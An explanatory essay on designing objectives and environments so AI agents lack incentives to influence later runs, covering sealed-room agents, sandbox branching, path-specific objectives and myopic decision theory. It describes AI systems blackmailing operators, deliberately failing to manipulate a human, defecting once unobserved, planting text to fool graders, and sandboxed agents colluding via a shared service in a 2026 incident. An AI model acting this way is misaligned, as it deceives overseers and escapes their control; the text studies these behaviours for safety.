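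The remedy is to make the agent favour world-models in which the outside world stands still during an episode. Each candidate model has a limited memory for predicting events within an episode and an unlimited memory it can use only between episodes. Each extra cell of limited memory multiplies the model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, needing five more cells reduces the weight by a factor of 100,000. A model in which outside events change this episode's reward has to compute those events before it outputs the reward, which takes up limited memory. A model that treats the room as sealed can compute them after the episode, using the unlimited memory.

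Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that does not depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. Their safety theorem concerns the limit as β approaches 0. In that limit, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three claims:

- The model that BoMAI plans with eventually becomes as accurate as one likes about what will happen under its own policy.
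- If β is small enough, this model very probably ends up using no more limited memory than a perfectly accurate model.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign uses more limited memory than a perfectly accurate one.

Together these leave only benign models. The third claim is an assumption, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

The journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), offers preliminary evidence for this assumption. The researchers used a public leaderboard of agents to find the smallest neural network that performed above the median in each of ten simulated environments. The environments had between 2 and 24 state variables, the networks' widest layers had between 8 and 1,600 units, and larger environments generally went with wider layers. This is weak support because the assumption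 compares two explanations of the same rewards, whereas the data compare different tasks. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to have settled the matter, and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For the period before that, "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" argues informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door early ends its rewards, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. BoMAI is useful as a precise statement of what a seal must achieve, but nobody could run it as specified, because it has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

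### Effects after the door opens

The agent's influence leaves the room with the operator, who has read whatever the agent wrote. If that was a proposal for a new cancer treatment, people outside are meant to use it. The effects may last for decades and may even reach later episodes, because the operator who returns has been living in the changed world. The design only prevents these effects from changing the rewards of the episode that caused them. BoMAI's causal footprint therefore has no fixed limit, but BoMAI has a reason to control only the state inside the room.

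A reset removes the arrow from the agent's action to the state that later runs inherit. A seal keeps that arrow but puts the reward before it. (Context swapping instead lets the change affect later rewards and gives those rewards to a different learner.)

An agent with no incentive to influence the outside world can still influence it badly. Cohen and colleagues note that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correct ones. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the faults and try again. For example, operators could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against a new proposal. The journal version also describes a variant in which two agents debate inside one box and both lose if the door opens early. But trying again works only for mistakes that people can recover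 from. If run 1 produces a convincing but faulty table and somebody installs it, run 2 fails, even though the failure could not have increased run 1's reward.

They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it does not care about the outside world, it would have no incentive to call off the threat. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This argument is fairly persuasive for a room with one person in it, although they acknowledge that the operator might carry out the agent's plan unknowingly. It is less persuasive for software, where a scheduled job can put a change into effect without any further human decision.

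### Sandboxes, snapshots and branches

For run 1, the room corresponds to an isolated copy of the files and the database. The trainer records a score as the reward while the copy is still isolated, and opening the door means letting the changes into the shared state. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 supply these parts. Their builders wanted to protect data and let agents try alternatives, so treating the systems as episode boundaries is an inference from how they work.

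The simplest way to seal the environment is to use a disposable sandbox, which the trainer deletes after scoring. Another is to take a snapshot, let the run edit the environment, and restore the snapshot afterwards. *DeltaBox* (2026) does this for files and process memory together, so that a restored program's memory does not refer to files that no longer exist. On coding tasks that required frequent saving and restoring, it cut the share of total time spent managing state from 39–51% with earlier methods to 1–2%.

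A third option is a private branch, a version of the data that stores only the run's changes and shares everything else with the original. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, built a branching file system for agents that try several solutions in parallel. Each attempt runs in its own branch, isolated from the others. Committing a successful attempt applies all its changes to the original at once, and aborting an unsuccessful one discards them. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original held 100 files or 10,000.

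To seal an episode, the trainer must score the branch before merging it. In Wang and Zheng's design, an attempt can commit as soon as its tests pass. If the trainer scores it later from the shared workspace, other programs may already have reacted to the changes, and their reactions can affect the score.

In the database example, suppose run 1 has rebuilt the table, and its own reward is 0.7. What run 2 gets depends on the arrangement:

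| Arrangement | Table that run 2 finds | Run 2's reward | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable sandbox | Old | 0.5 | The rebuild |
| Live table, snapshot restored after scoring | Old, if run 2 starts after the restore | 0.5 | The rebuild, and any records others added since the snapshot |
| Private branch, never merged | Old, unless run 2 knows to use the branch | 0.5 or 0.9 | Certainty about which version to use |
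| Reviewed merge after scoring | New, if the reviewer approves it in time | 0.9 | Time, and the reviewer's attention |

Restoring a snapshot of a live database is the least effective of these seals. Run 2 might read the rebuilt table before the restore and influence something that run 1's grader checks. The restore can also delete other programs' work.

A less obvious problem with leaving branches unmerged is that versions of the same table accumulate. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) reports that users of Bauplan, a data platform, created over a million branches in one quarter, so several versions of a table are now likely to exist at any moment. Business users who ask a question about that table have neither the knowledge nor the access to choose between them.

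Isolation also makes agents repeat each other's work. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) argues that agents exploring a database send many similar queries, and that the database should let these queries share intermediate results instead of isolating each one. Sharing would save a lot of computation, but it would also mean that every run could influence every other run before any of them had a score. One compromise would be to let runs read a shared store of results that stays read-only until scoring is over.

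Branching is also harder for databases than for files. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the five systems tested completed *BranchBench* (2026), a benchmark for databases that agents branch repeatedly. Systems that were quick to create branches became 5 to 4,000 times slower at reading, while systems that read quickly took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch. In a 1,000-step search, one database completed 3% of the steps before reaching its limit on simultaneous branches. These results are discouraging for training runs that need thousands of branches, but much less relevant to a company that wants one branch per maintenance job.

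### Merging after the score

A reviewed merge is the closest match to the operator leaving the room, because the change can be useful afterwards. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for large collections of analytical tables. Agents work on isolated branches, and humans review and publish the changes. Each data pipeline runs on a temporary branch and ends with a single merge, so either all its outputs become visible or none do. For the table, a single merge removes the gap between taking the old version offline and installing the new one, during which run 2 would have earned 0.

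*Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (2025) gives the example of an agent repairing a failed pipeline. An engineer requests the repair and writes a verifier, a program that checks whether the result meets minimum criteria for acceptance. The agent writes only to a branch. The platform then runs the verifier, and an engineer supervises the review and merge. In the prototype from *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (2025), the verifier is a function that takes a branch and returns yes or no.

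A verifier catches only what its author thought to check. If the rebuilt table contains every record but not in the original order, it would pass a check for missing records and still be useless for audits that rely on that order. An engineer might notice the problem, but snapshots don't necessarily make it easier to spot. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), existing snapshot systems for agents can undo a run but do not show what each command did to the files.

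Reviews also take time. Let q be the probability that the reviewer approves the rebuilt table before run 2 starts. Run 2's expected reward is then 0.5 + 0.4q, and the expected total over both runs is

0.7 + 0.5 + 0.4q = 1.2 + 0.4q

Writing only the report gives a total of 1.3, so the rebuild is worth doing only if q is above 0.25. If the reviewer usually arrives after run 2 has begun, it is better not to rebuild.

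Even a prompt and competent reviewer gives run 1 no reason to rebuild the table, because a score based only on run 1's own task still favours the plain action. The easiest solution is to make rebuilding the table a separate task and score the finished table on its branch. The scorer would then reward a well-organized table without waiting to see how run 2 does.

How well the seal works depends on how the score relates to the review. If the trainer fixes the score first and ignores the reviewer's decision, run 1 gains nothing by misleading the reviewer. If the score includes the reviewer's opinion of the branch, run 1 has a reason to make the branch look good, much as BoMAI has a reason to be convincing, but still no reason to control what happens after the merge. If the score waits for run 2's real result, the table can affect the reward again. Testing the table on a copy of run 2 inside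 the branch keeps the live system out of the score but still rewards tricks, as the frozen decision-maker did in the MONA loan experiment.

If the trainer stores run 1's score in the database that run 1's branch will later merge into, the merge could overwrite the score before the training algorithm reads it. To get the software equivalent of rewards "set in silicon", the trainer should store scores where no merge can change them, or finish the training update before the merge.

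Running several branches at once causes further problems. Wang and Zheng make the original read-only while branches exist, which prevents conflicts but would stop all other software from adding records to a live table. The first branch to commit also invalidates its siblings, and they have not yet built a way to merge several branches. If one run rebuilds the table and another corrects a different table, the slower run's work is lost. In training that compares parallel runs, a run might even raise its relative score by committing early and invalidating the others' branches. Scoring every branch before merging any would prevent this.

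### What the seal has to enclose

A sandboxed run can still affect shared state if its sandbox is connected to systems outside it. Suppose run 1 works in a fresh container and rebuilds a table in the production database through an open connection. The table remains after the trainer deletes the container, and other programs could have used it before run 1 had its score. Ang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent explores alternative database designs from a Python session. Branching only the Python session lets the agent's experimental changes leak into the other branches through the database, while branching only the database leaves Python with outdated information about the database's structure. Ang and colleagues conclude that a branch has to include everything the live session depends on.

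Some of those things belong to other people. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) points out that restoring files cannot "un-send" a web request. It suggests giving the sandbox a way to reverse each outside action it permits, for example by shutting down a cloud server that the agent started. That can limit the bill, but it does not seal the environment, because other systems may have responded to the server while it was running. The sandbox also cannot make someone forget an email that the agent sent.

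Wang and Zheng propose holding outside actions back until the commit and discarding them if the run aborts. This is a much better way to keep influence from returning before the reward, provided that the commit comes after the score. However, run 1 cannot use a reply to a message it has not yet sent. Ang and colleagues suggest replaying recorded responses from outside services or simulating them. This would let some tasks that need replies continue, but how well they work would depend on how closely the recording or simulation matches the real service.

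An incident in July 2026 showed how a shared service can undo the separation between sandboxes. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. The agents' separate sandboxes used the same internal service, and METR understands that nobody had explicitly designed it to keep its users apart.

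The second step of the four-step argument failed because each agent could affect things outside its own sandbox while it was still working, and other agents could respond before its run ended. A diagram with one box per sandbox would not have shown this path because it would have left out the service that connected the sandboxes. If designers cannot close a channel like this, they have to treat all the runs that can reach it as occupying one room and score them all before letting any of the group's changes out. Even then, the runs could still influence one another's scores.

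## Objectives that ignore effects carried by shared state

A seal keeps run 1's changes from reaching other programs until run 1 has its score. If other runs need those changes immediately, a designer can leave the environment open and change the scoring instead, so that run 1 gets no credit for benefits that pass through certain parts of the shared state.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they compare drugs. Suppose one HIV drug raises patients' immune-cell counts more than another, partly because patients skip fewer doses of it. A doctor who wants to compare the drugs themselves has to leave out the part of the difference that comes from skipped doses. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) describes a rule by Nabi and colleagues that does this. It chooses the treatment with the best effect on the cell count while holding each patient's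 dose-taking at what it would have been under a reference treatment. The effect that remains is path-specific, meaning that it is carried along some causal paths but not others. In "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives", Farquhar and colleagues train agents to maximize a path-specific effect on their reward.

### Delicate and stable state

The method divides the environment's state into a robust part and a delicate part. State is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a reward may be hard to specify:

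- There is no ethical ranking of the possible values, or it would be wrong to write one down.
- A ranking exists, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- Nobody can enforce the reward, because the state includes the mechanism that computes it.
- The law forbids the reward, as it might for an agent that moves a market price.
- The designers choose not to reward the state, for example because another agent uses it to measure performance.

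Shared files can easily have the third and fifth features. A grader's configuration file has the third, and a log that a scheduler uses to decide which agent gets more work has the fifth. A table of records is a borderline case. Designers can reward a well-organized table directly if they can describe one and check for it, but they might still treat the table as delicate because an agent could plant something in it that misleads run 2 or its grader.

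The method is safe only if delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives fumbling, and even use as a mallet. In their software example, making a user type "Delete my_repo" before deleting a repository prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker, whereas a secret password would help with both. Their method is suited to state that is protected against accidents but not against attackers.

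### Scoring an action with a substituted state

The objective takes four steps to calculate:

1. Split the state into a robust part S and a delicate part Z.
2. Choose a default action ā, and assume that the agent will follow its currently expected policy π afterwards.
3. Work out how Z would have evolved after ā. Call the result Z(ā).
4. Score each candidate action a by the return it would produce if the delicate state took the values Z(ā), while the robust state responded to a as usual.

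As a formula,

score(a) = E[ U under action a and policy π, with Z set to Z(ā) ]

The path-specific effect is this score minus the expected return of the default action. That return is the same for every candidate, so subtracting it does not change which one is best.

The substitution deletes the arrows from the action and the later robust state into the delicate state, Z. By the graphical criterion, the agent then has no instrumental control incentive on Z. The arrows out of Z remain, so Z still affects the reward, and the agent can still observe Z and respond to it.

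In the database example, suppose the trainer scores run 1 on both runs' rewards and the default is to write only the report.

| Run 1's action | Score with the table treated as robust | Score with the table held at its default |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |
| Rebuild | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

If the table is on the delicate list, the agent leaves it alone. This holds whether run 2's agent reads the table (variant A) or a nightly script does (variant B), because the objective substitutes the old version of the table and calculates all later effects from that version.

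The plain action still scores higher than rebuilding if the default is changed to rebuilding. The score is then calculated as if the table had been rebuilt, whatever run 1 does, so rebuilding loses 0.1 and gains nothing. The plain action is worth 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, and rebuilding is worth 1.6.

Applying the incentive boundary to this altered graph gives a third way to bound the episode. The table and run 2's choice fall outside this boundary, and R2 remains only as a utility that run 1 cannot affect. The boundary depends on which state the designer has listed as delicate, but the footprint doesn't, because a rebuilt table would raise run 2's actual reward to 0.9 whether or not it was listed.

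### Three ways to estimate the default

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three sources for the substituted values. For the shared table, they would work as follows:

- A policy baseline simulates a trusted default policy. The designer might simulate a run that only writes the report while other software keeps adding records.
- A state baseline uses a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, such as how much messier the table gets each day.
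- A fixed state uses a recorded value, such as the table as run 1 found it.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. In all three cases, the substituted value must not depend on anything the agent's action causes, since that would restore the deleted path. It also must not depend on the policy being learned, or the standard convergence results for training would no longer apply. An inaccurate estimate that meets the first condition still removes the incentive, though it may lead to worse decisions.

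Suppose run 2 would earn 0.6 with the table as run 1 found it, but other software makes the table messier before run 2 starts, which lowers that reward to 0.5. Run 1 can write a separate guide to the table, and the guide is robust state. Writing it lowers run 1's reward by 0.15. The guide would raise run 2's reward by 0.2 with the messier table and by 0.1 with the earlier one.

| Baseline | Score without the guide | Score with the guide |
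|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.65 + 0.7 = 1.35 |
| Fixed state | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.65 + 0.7 = 1.35 |

The policy baseline correctly favours the guide, but using the fixed state leads to an underestimate of how much run 2 will depend on it. Neither creates an incentive to change the table in run 1.

Branching databases could make the policy baseline easier to apply. A designer could run the default on one branch, add run 1's real report to the resulting table, and have a copy of run 2 work from that table. Run 1's score would then use the copy's reward instead of run 2's real reward. This would require an extra run for every action scored.

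### Taylor's self-consistent rule

The idea of ignoring a causal channel is older. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalized a suggestion by Chris Olah in which the agent's own behaviour supplies the default. Let d be the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, B the state to ignore and C the outcome. The rule scores an alternative d′ by

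v_d(d′) = E[ U(C) ], where B comes from an action drawn from d, and C comes from that B together with an action drawn from d′

The agent may use d if no d′ scores higher. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a d exists. In the database example, the plain action is better by 0.1 whatever state the table is in, so the only solution is to write just the report every time.

In Taylor's own, less straightforward example, an AI can shut down immediately, press its shutdown button, make 10 paperclips (after which humans press the button) or destroy the button and make 9. If nobody presses the button, the AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes. If somebody does, its utility is 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button itself and 0 for the other two actions. No action is the best one given the button state it leads to. If the AI shuts down, the button stays unpressed,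 so it should have made 10 paperclips. If it makes 10 paperclips, humans press the button, so it should have shut down.

The solution is to choose between these two actions at random. With even odds, each has a calculated value of 5. But the actual utility is always 0, because the AI either makes no paperclips with the button unpressed or makes 10 with it pressed. A policy can therefore have a high calculated value when the channel is held fixed but never achieve it.

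*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, uses a separate, unoptimized distribution of actions for the default, which is closer to the later method. A commenter objects that this distribution may be a poor predictor of what will actually happen. If the default is to act at random and humans would never press the button in response, the AI will be sure that nobody will press it and won't check. The commenter also worries that the AI might modify itself to keep its assumed probabilities fixed when new evidence arrives.

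A commenter on Taylor's post raises a related problem with how the AI responds to evidence. A coin determines whether somebody will press the button, and the AI sees the coin before choosing to make a paperclip or a staple. It should make whichever product suits the button's coming state, but under the rule it ignores the coin and always makes the product with the higher possible reward. Another commenter replies that this is what ignoring the channel means. However, many agents need to respond to warnings about state they are not supposed to influence.

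The policy baseline can allow for this because it forecasts the delicate state from the current situation. If run 1 reads a notice that the maintenance team will rebuild the table tonight, the forecast includes the rebuild, which a fixed state would omit, and run 1 can write its report accordingly.

### The barging experiment

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their objective in a small grid world, where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long way always works but earns only 1, because the ice-cream has melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and that person's position is the delicate state. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the path.

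An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way. The path-specific objective fixes the position at "on the path", so the short way scores 0 even after barging, and an agent trained on this objective takes the long way. The last column below represents what the designers want by subtracting 11 for barging, a penalty the agent never receives.

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward earned | Path-specific score | Reward with barging penalty |
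|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Usually takes the long way, but adapts | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The last agent sometimes barges by accident, and then takes the short way because the person is already in the river. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, since an agent that never took the short way would do worse even after the penalty. Similarly, run 1 could use a table that another run had rebuilt. But the objective doesn't encourage the agent to help the person out of the river, or run 1 to repair a table it broke by accident.

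### Slowing preference drift

The second experiment reused Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service and population-based training. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the service as robust, reasoning that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but should not try to change people's tastes.

Training ran for 2,000 steps, with a round of selection every 10 steps. The change applied only to the score used for selection. The fixed-state version scored recommenders as if users still had their original preferences. The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumed that each user liked their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

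Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary selection. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

They also tested context swapping, which moves recommenders between audiences. It looked effective at first because it slowed the recommenders' learning. But it also acted as a regularizer, discouraging them from fitting one audience too closely. This improved their accuracy, and preferences eventually drifted more than they did without swapping. Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted policy baseline with two flaws. Recommenders eventually return to the same audience, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. The audiences also grow apart instead of starting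 each decision from the same point.

Preferences still drifted under the new objective, so removing the incentive to influence them did not eliminate the influence. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more by showing people the same topics repeatedly.

The fixed-state version suggests a precaution for a company that runs each version of an agent on its own persistent database and keeps the one that scores best. The company could test all the versions on copies of one original database. A version could then no longer score better because it had arranged its own database to make later tasks easier, but it would still influence the live database.

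### Effects that experiments cannot measure

The score sometimes requires one event to have two values at once. Suppose a program reads run 1's report and converts the table to the report's format, and run 2 then reads both the report and the table. If only the table is delicate, the score measures how run 2 would do with run 1's real report and the table that the default report would have produced.

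Suppose each of run 1's possible actions produces a report in format X half the time and format Y half the time, and run 2 succeeds only if the report and the table match, as they do in every real run. If the day's first request determines the format regardless of run 1's action, the real report also matches the default table, and run 2's success rate in the calculation is 100%. If chance decides the format separately for each action, the rate is 50%. Trying each action a million times would produce the same data in both cases.

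Farquhar and colleagues rely on a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that experiments cannot identify a path-specific effect if the action influences a variable that affects the outcome along both a path the objective keeps and one it cuts. Here that variable is the report. Over more than one time step, such variables are hard to avoid, because the robust state after one step usually affects later rewards directly and also affects the later delicate state.

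Simulation helps if designers can replay both actions with the same random draws or reasonably assume that the draws are independent. Software is easier to replay than a patient's life, but a run that uses a live outside service may not repeat exactly.

Selecting logged runs where the table was unaltered is no substitute for restoring the old table, because the selection can bias the result. A comment on *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes an AI that enters a lottery and arranges for somebody to press its shutdown button if it loses. The AI has won in every case where the button isn't pressed. The same error can occur with the table. Suppose easy and hard days are equally common, and run 2 earns 0.9 from the old table on easy days and 0.1 on hard days. If run 1 alters the table only on hard days, the logs with an unaltered table all come from easy days, and run 2 averages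 0.9 in them. Restoring the old table every day would give an average of 0.5.

### Harm that the objective leaves out

Holding the table fixed removes both the credit for improving it and the penalty for damaging it. Suppose run 1 can take a shortcut that raises its reward to 0.85 but leaves the table unusable, so that run 2 earns 0.

| Run 1's action | Actual total | Score with the table held at its default |
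|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Rebuild | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Shortcut | 0.85 | 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.35 |

An agent trained on the actual total would avoid the shortcut, while one trained on the path-specific objective would take it. That objective doesn't reward breaking the table, but it doesn't penalize it either. Stability therefore matters, and many databases are not stable in this sense, because an unplanned change to one column can break every program that reads it. State like that needs other protection, such as restricted permissions or a check before changes take effect.

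Some side effects are also systematic. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose current outlook makes radicalizing content the most interesting available. A recommender that optimizes only for today's clicks will radicalize this user just as reliably as one that intends to. The underlying problem, which Armstrong and Gorman (2021) analyse in *Counterfactual control incentives*, is that a variable can carry information about the agent's utility even when the agent has no incentive to control it. Replacing one variable while leaving everything else unchanged works well when the variables are independent, but it can mislead when they are not. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and leave such side effects to future work. They add that a single bad example can show that a system is unstable, but nobody knows how to prove one stable.

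*Human Control* (2023) identifies a similar gap in methods for keeping AI systems open to shutdown. Under one method, causal indifference, an agent tries to do well whether or not a human orders it to shut down, while ignoring its own influence on whether the order is given. The paper classifies this as a special case of a path-specific objective. Such an agent prepares for shutdown and avoids building helpers that would resist it. But the safety proof assumes that an agent indifferent to the order will leave the human alert enough to give the order when necessary. Similarly, an agent with no reason to mislead the reviewer of its database edits may still leave that reviewer badly informed.

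*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies AI systems that can change what people want, makes a broader criticism. It groups the 2022 method with others that judge outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI. In one of its examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does not pursue it. If an AI persuades him to become one, he will come to dislike the life. These methods would still favor persuading him and then keeping him writing, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI, even though he will be unhappy.

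The two papers define incentives differently, which is why this seems to contradict the claim that the method removes the incentive. Under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, the agent has an incentive to influence Derek's preferences if it gains by changing them. Under the later paper's definition, it has one if every optimal policy changes them, even as a side effect. Both papers are right on their own definitions, and the second definition is more useful for predicting what will happen to Derek.

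The same paper proposes a stricter test: a policy must do at least as well as inaction on every reward function a person might come to have. If we adapt the test by giving each later user of the table a separate reward function, it rejects the shortcut, because run 2 does worse. It also rejects a rebuild that helps run 2 but makes audits harder. According to the paper, doing nothing may be the only policy that passes.

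Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their training creates an agent that does not intend to use the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive. It also proves that intention requires the same kind of path that a control incentive does. Cutting these paths therefore rules out both for an agent that is optimal under the altered objective, though training may not have produced such an agent.

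### Agents employed to edit shared state

If an objective ignores effects carried by shared state, a maintenance agent whose only job is to improve the table would get the same score whatever it did. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows the effect of a similar objective in two small games. In the first, an agent is strong 90% of the time, and an opponent attacks if it believes the agent is weak. Ordinary training teaches the agent to defend every time, which hides its weakness. With the path-specific objective, which removes the influence of the agent's choice on the opponent, the agent learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

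In the second game, the agent sees a number and sends a signal to another player, who bets on what the number is. The agent earns utility only through that bet. Once the trainer cuts this path, all policies are equally good and the agent learns nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, in which the trainer adopts a better-scoring policy only if it passes a check for deception. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe starting policy. It also checked every possible situation, which is feasible in tiny one-step games but might not be in a real database. A verifier that tests edits on a branch before merging them works similarly but checks fewer situations.

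MONA instead cuts paths according to when the effects occur. The MONA paper by Farquhar and colleagues uses the same graphical criterion to prove that an agent taking a step has a control incentive on the state right after that step, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but on no later state or reward. The overseer can still approve of the rebuild because of its expected benefits. One could combine the two methods by adding the overseer's approval to run 1's path-specific score. Run 1 would then have a reason to change the table again, but only in ways that the overseer approves of.

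The delicate list can also cover only part of the table. Suppose a rebuild that reorders the records raises run 2's reward from 0.5 to 0.9, and planting misleading text in a comments column would raise it to 0.95 by fooling run 2's grader. If only the comments column is delicate, run 1 gets full credit for the reordering but none for the planted text, so the rebuild scores 1.6 with or without that text.

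A narrow list is easier to evade. If run 2 also reads a cached copy of the comments that is not on the list, run 1 can plant the text there and score 1.65. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that the absence of an incentive on a variable has practical meaning only if no other variable is a proxy for it. The list therefore has to cover every copy, index and summary in shared state through which the same content could reach run 2.

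## Agents that plan as if they cannot affect later decisions

A path-specific objective changes the score that the trainer gives run 1. A designer can instead change the causal model that run 1 plans with, so that run 1 chooses as if some of its effects would not happen. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, calls this counterfactual planning. The agent finds the best action in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world, then takes that action in the real world.

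Holtman counts the decision theory in the blog post *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as an instance of this approach. The theory is meant to produce AI systems that do not deceive people. According to the post, deception probably cannot be defined well enough to forbid directly, so the theory more broadly rules out planning to influence any agent, including the agent's own future self.

### Cutting the last link

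Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the best expected consequences, counting only what the action causes. Before comparing its actions, an agent using LCDT (Lonely CDT) also finds every path in its causal model from its own decision to any other decision, whether its own later one or another agent's, and cuts the last link of each path.

Each later decision now lacks an input. The agent fills the gap from a fixed prior, which is a set of probabilities q(a) for its own possible actions:

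P(later decision) = Σ q(a) · P(later decision | do(A1 = a))

This gives the same answer whichever action the agent is considering. The cuts apply only while the agent is choosing, so it can still learn from an accurate model in which its actions influence others.

The argument for LCDT relies on small decision problems worked through by hand. It doesn't include a method for training a language model to plan this way.

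### Imitation and approval

In the iterated imitation problem, an agent tries to take the same one of two actions as a human. It earns 1 for each match in the first n − 1 rounds, where it knows what the human will do. A match in the last round earns a larger amount, V. If the agent has failed to match the human in every earlier round, the human copies its last action, so it is sure to earn V. Otherwise, the human's last action is random. Matching the human from the start is therefore worth

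(n − 1) + V/2

and failing on purpose is worth V. With five rounds and V = 10, that is 9 against 10, so a CDT agent deliberately fails four times. An LCDT agent cuts the links from its early actions to the human's last choice. Each early action then affects only the reward for its own round, and the agent matches the human every time.

In another problem, an agent cannot tell whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment. It faces one decision in training and then one in deployment. Defecting ends the game and earns 1 in training or 4 in deployment, while cooperating both times earns 0. If the agent defects with probability p at each decision, its expected utility is p + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 5/8. (The post gives 1/3, which answers an older puzzle with different payoffs.) An LCDT agent expects no benefit from getting past the overseer, so it always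 defects. Its designers would want this, because they would see the defection in training.

The same cut can leave the agent with no preference between actions. In the approval problem, the agent proposes an action and a human responds with 1 if it is the wanted action and 0 if it is not. LCDT cuts the link from the proposal to the human's response, so every proposal looks equally good, even if the agent knows which one the human wants. If a fixed formula compares the proposal with the wanted action instead, there is no link to a decision for LCDT to cut, and the agent chooses correctly. LCDT's authors acknowledge that an LCDT agent could not even ask somebody to open a door.

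"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" therefore proposes using LCDT mainly for imitation. The agent predicts what a trusted decision-maker would do and gets utility for matching that prediction, which doesn't require influencing anybody.

### The table with and without a second agent

Suppose run 1 follows LCDT and values both runs' rewards equally. In variant A, run 1 cuts the link from the table to run 2's decision. It then forecasts run 2's reward as a fixed number r, between 0.5 and 0.9 depending on the prior. In variant B, only the nightly script comes between the table and R2, so run 1 cuts no link.

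| | Plain | Rebuild | Run 1's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A (run 2 decides) | 0.8 + r | 0.7 + r | Plain, by 0.1 |
| Variant B (script) | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6 | Rebuild, by 0.3 |

LCDT distinguishes the two variants, which the footprint, the incentive boundary and the path-specific objective all treat alike. It was not presented as a way to define episodes, but if we use it as one, run 1's episode extends along each path until that path reaches another decision, however soon or late that is.

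It can end too soon even for run 1's own task. If a person or another model grades the report, the grade is also a decision, so LCDT cuts the link from the report to R1. Run 1 is then indifferent between a good report and a blank page. Holtman comments on the post that when a human supplies the reward, any random policy does equally well in the planning model. He thinks LCDT may perform very well while removing the incentive to manipulate bystanders if a sensor or ordinary software supplies the reward. The overseer's approval in MONA would have no effect on an agent that planned this way.

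A program could get around this through imitation, by rewarding run 1 for doing what a model of a trusted database engineer predicts the engineer would do. If the engineer would rebuild the table, run 1 would rebuild it in variant A too, even though its agent wouldn't expect to affect run 2.

"LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory" also considers some variants of LCDT. LCDT[N] lets influence pass through N decisions before cutting it off. With N = 1, run 1 counts its effect on run 2's decision and rebuilds the table in variant A, but such an agent also fails on purpose in the imitation problem. Symmetric CDT also cuts the links between other agents' decisions, so run 1 would not foresee run 3 reacting to run 2. A Nash LCDT agent assumes that later agents will make the choices that are worst for it, which the paper considers too paranoid to be competitive.

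### Starting work for a successor

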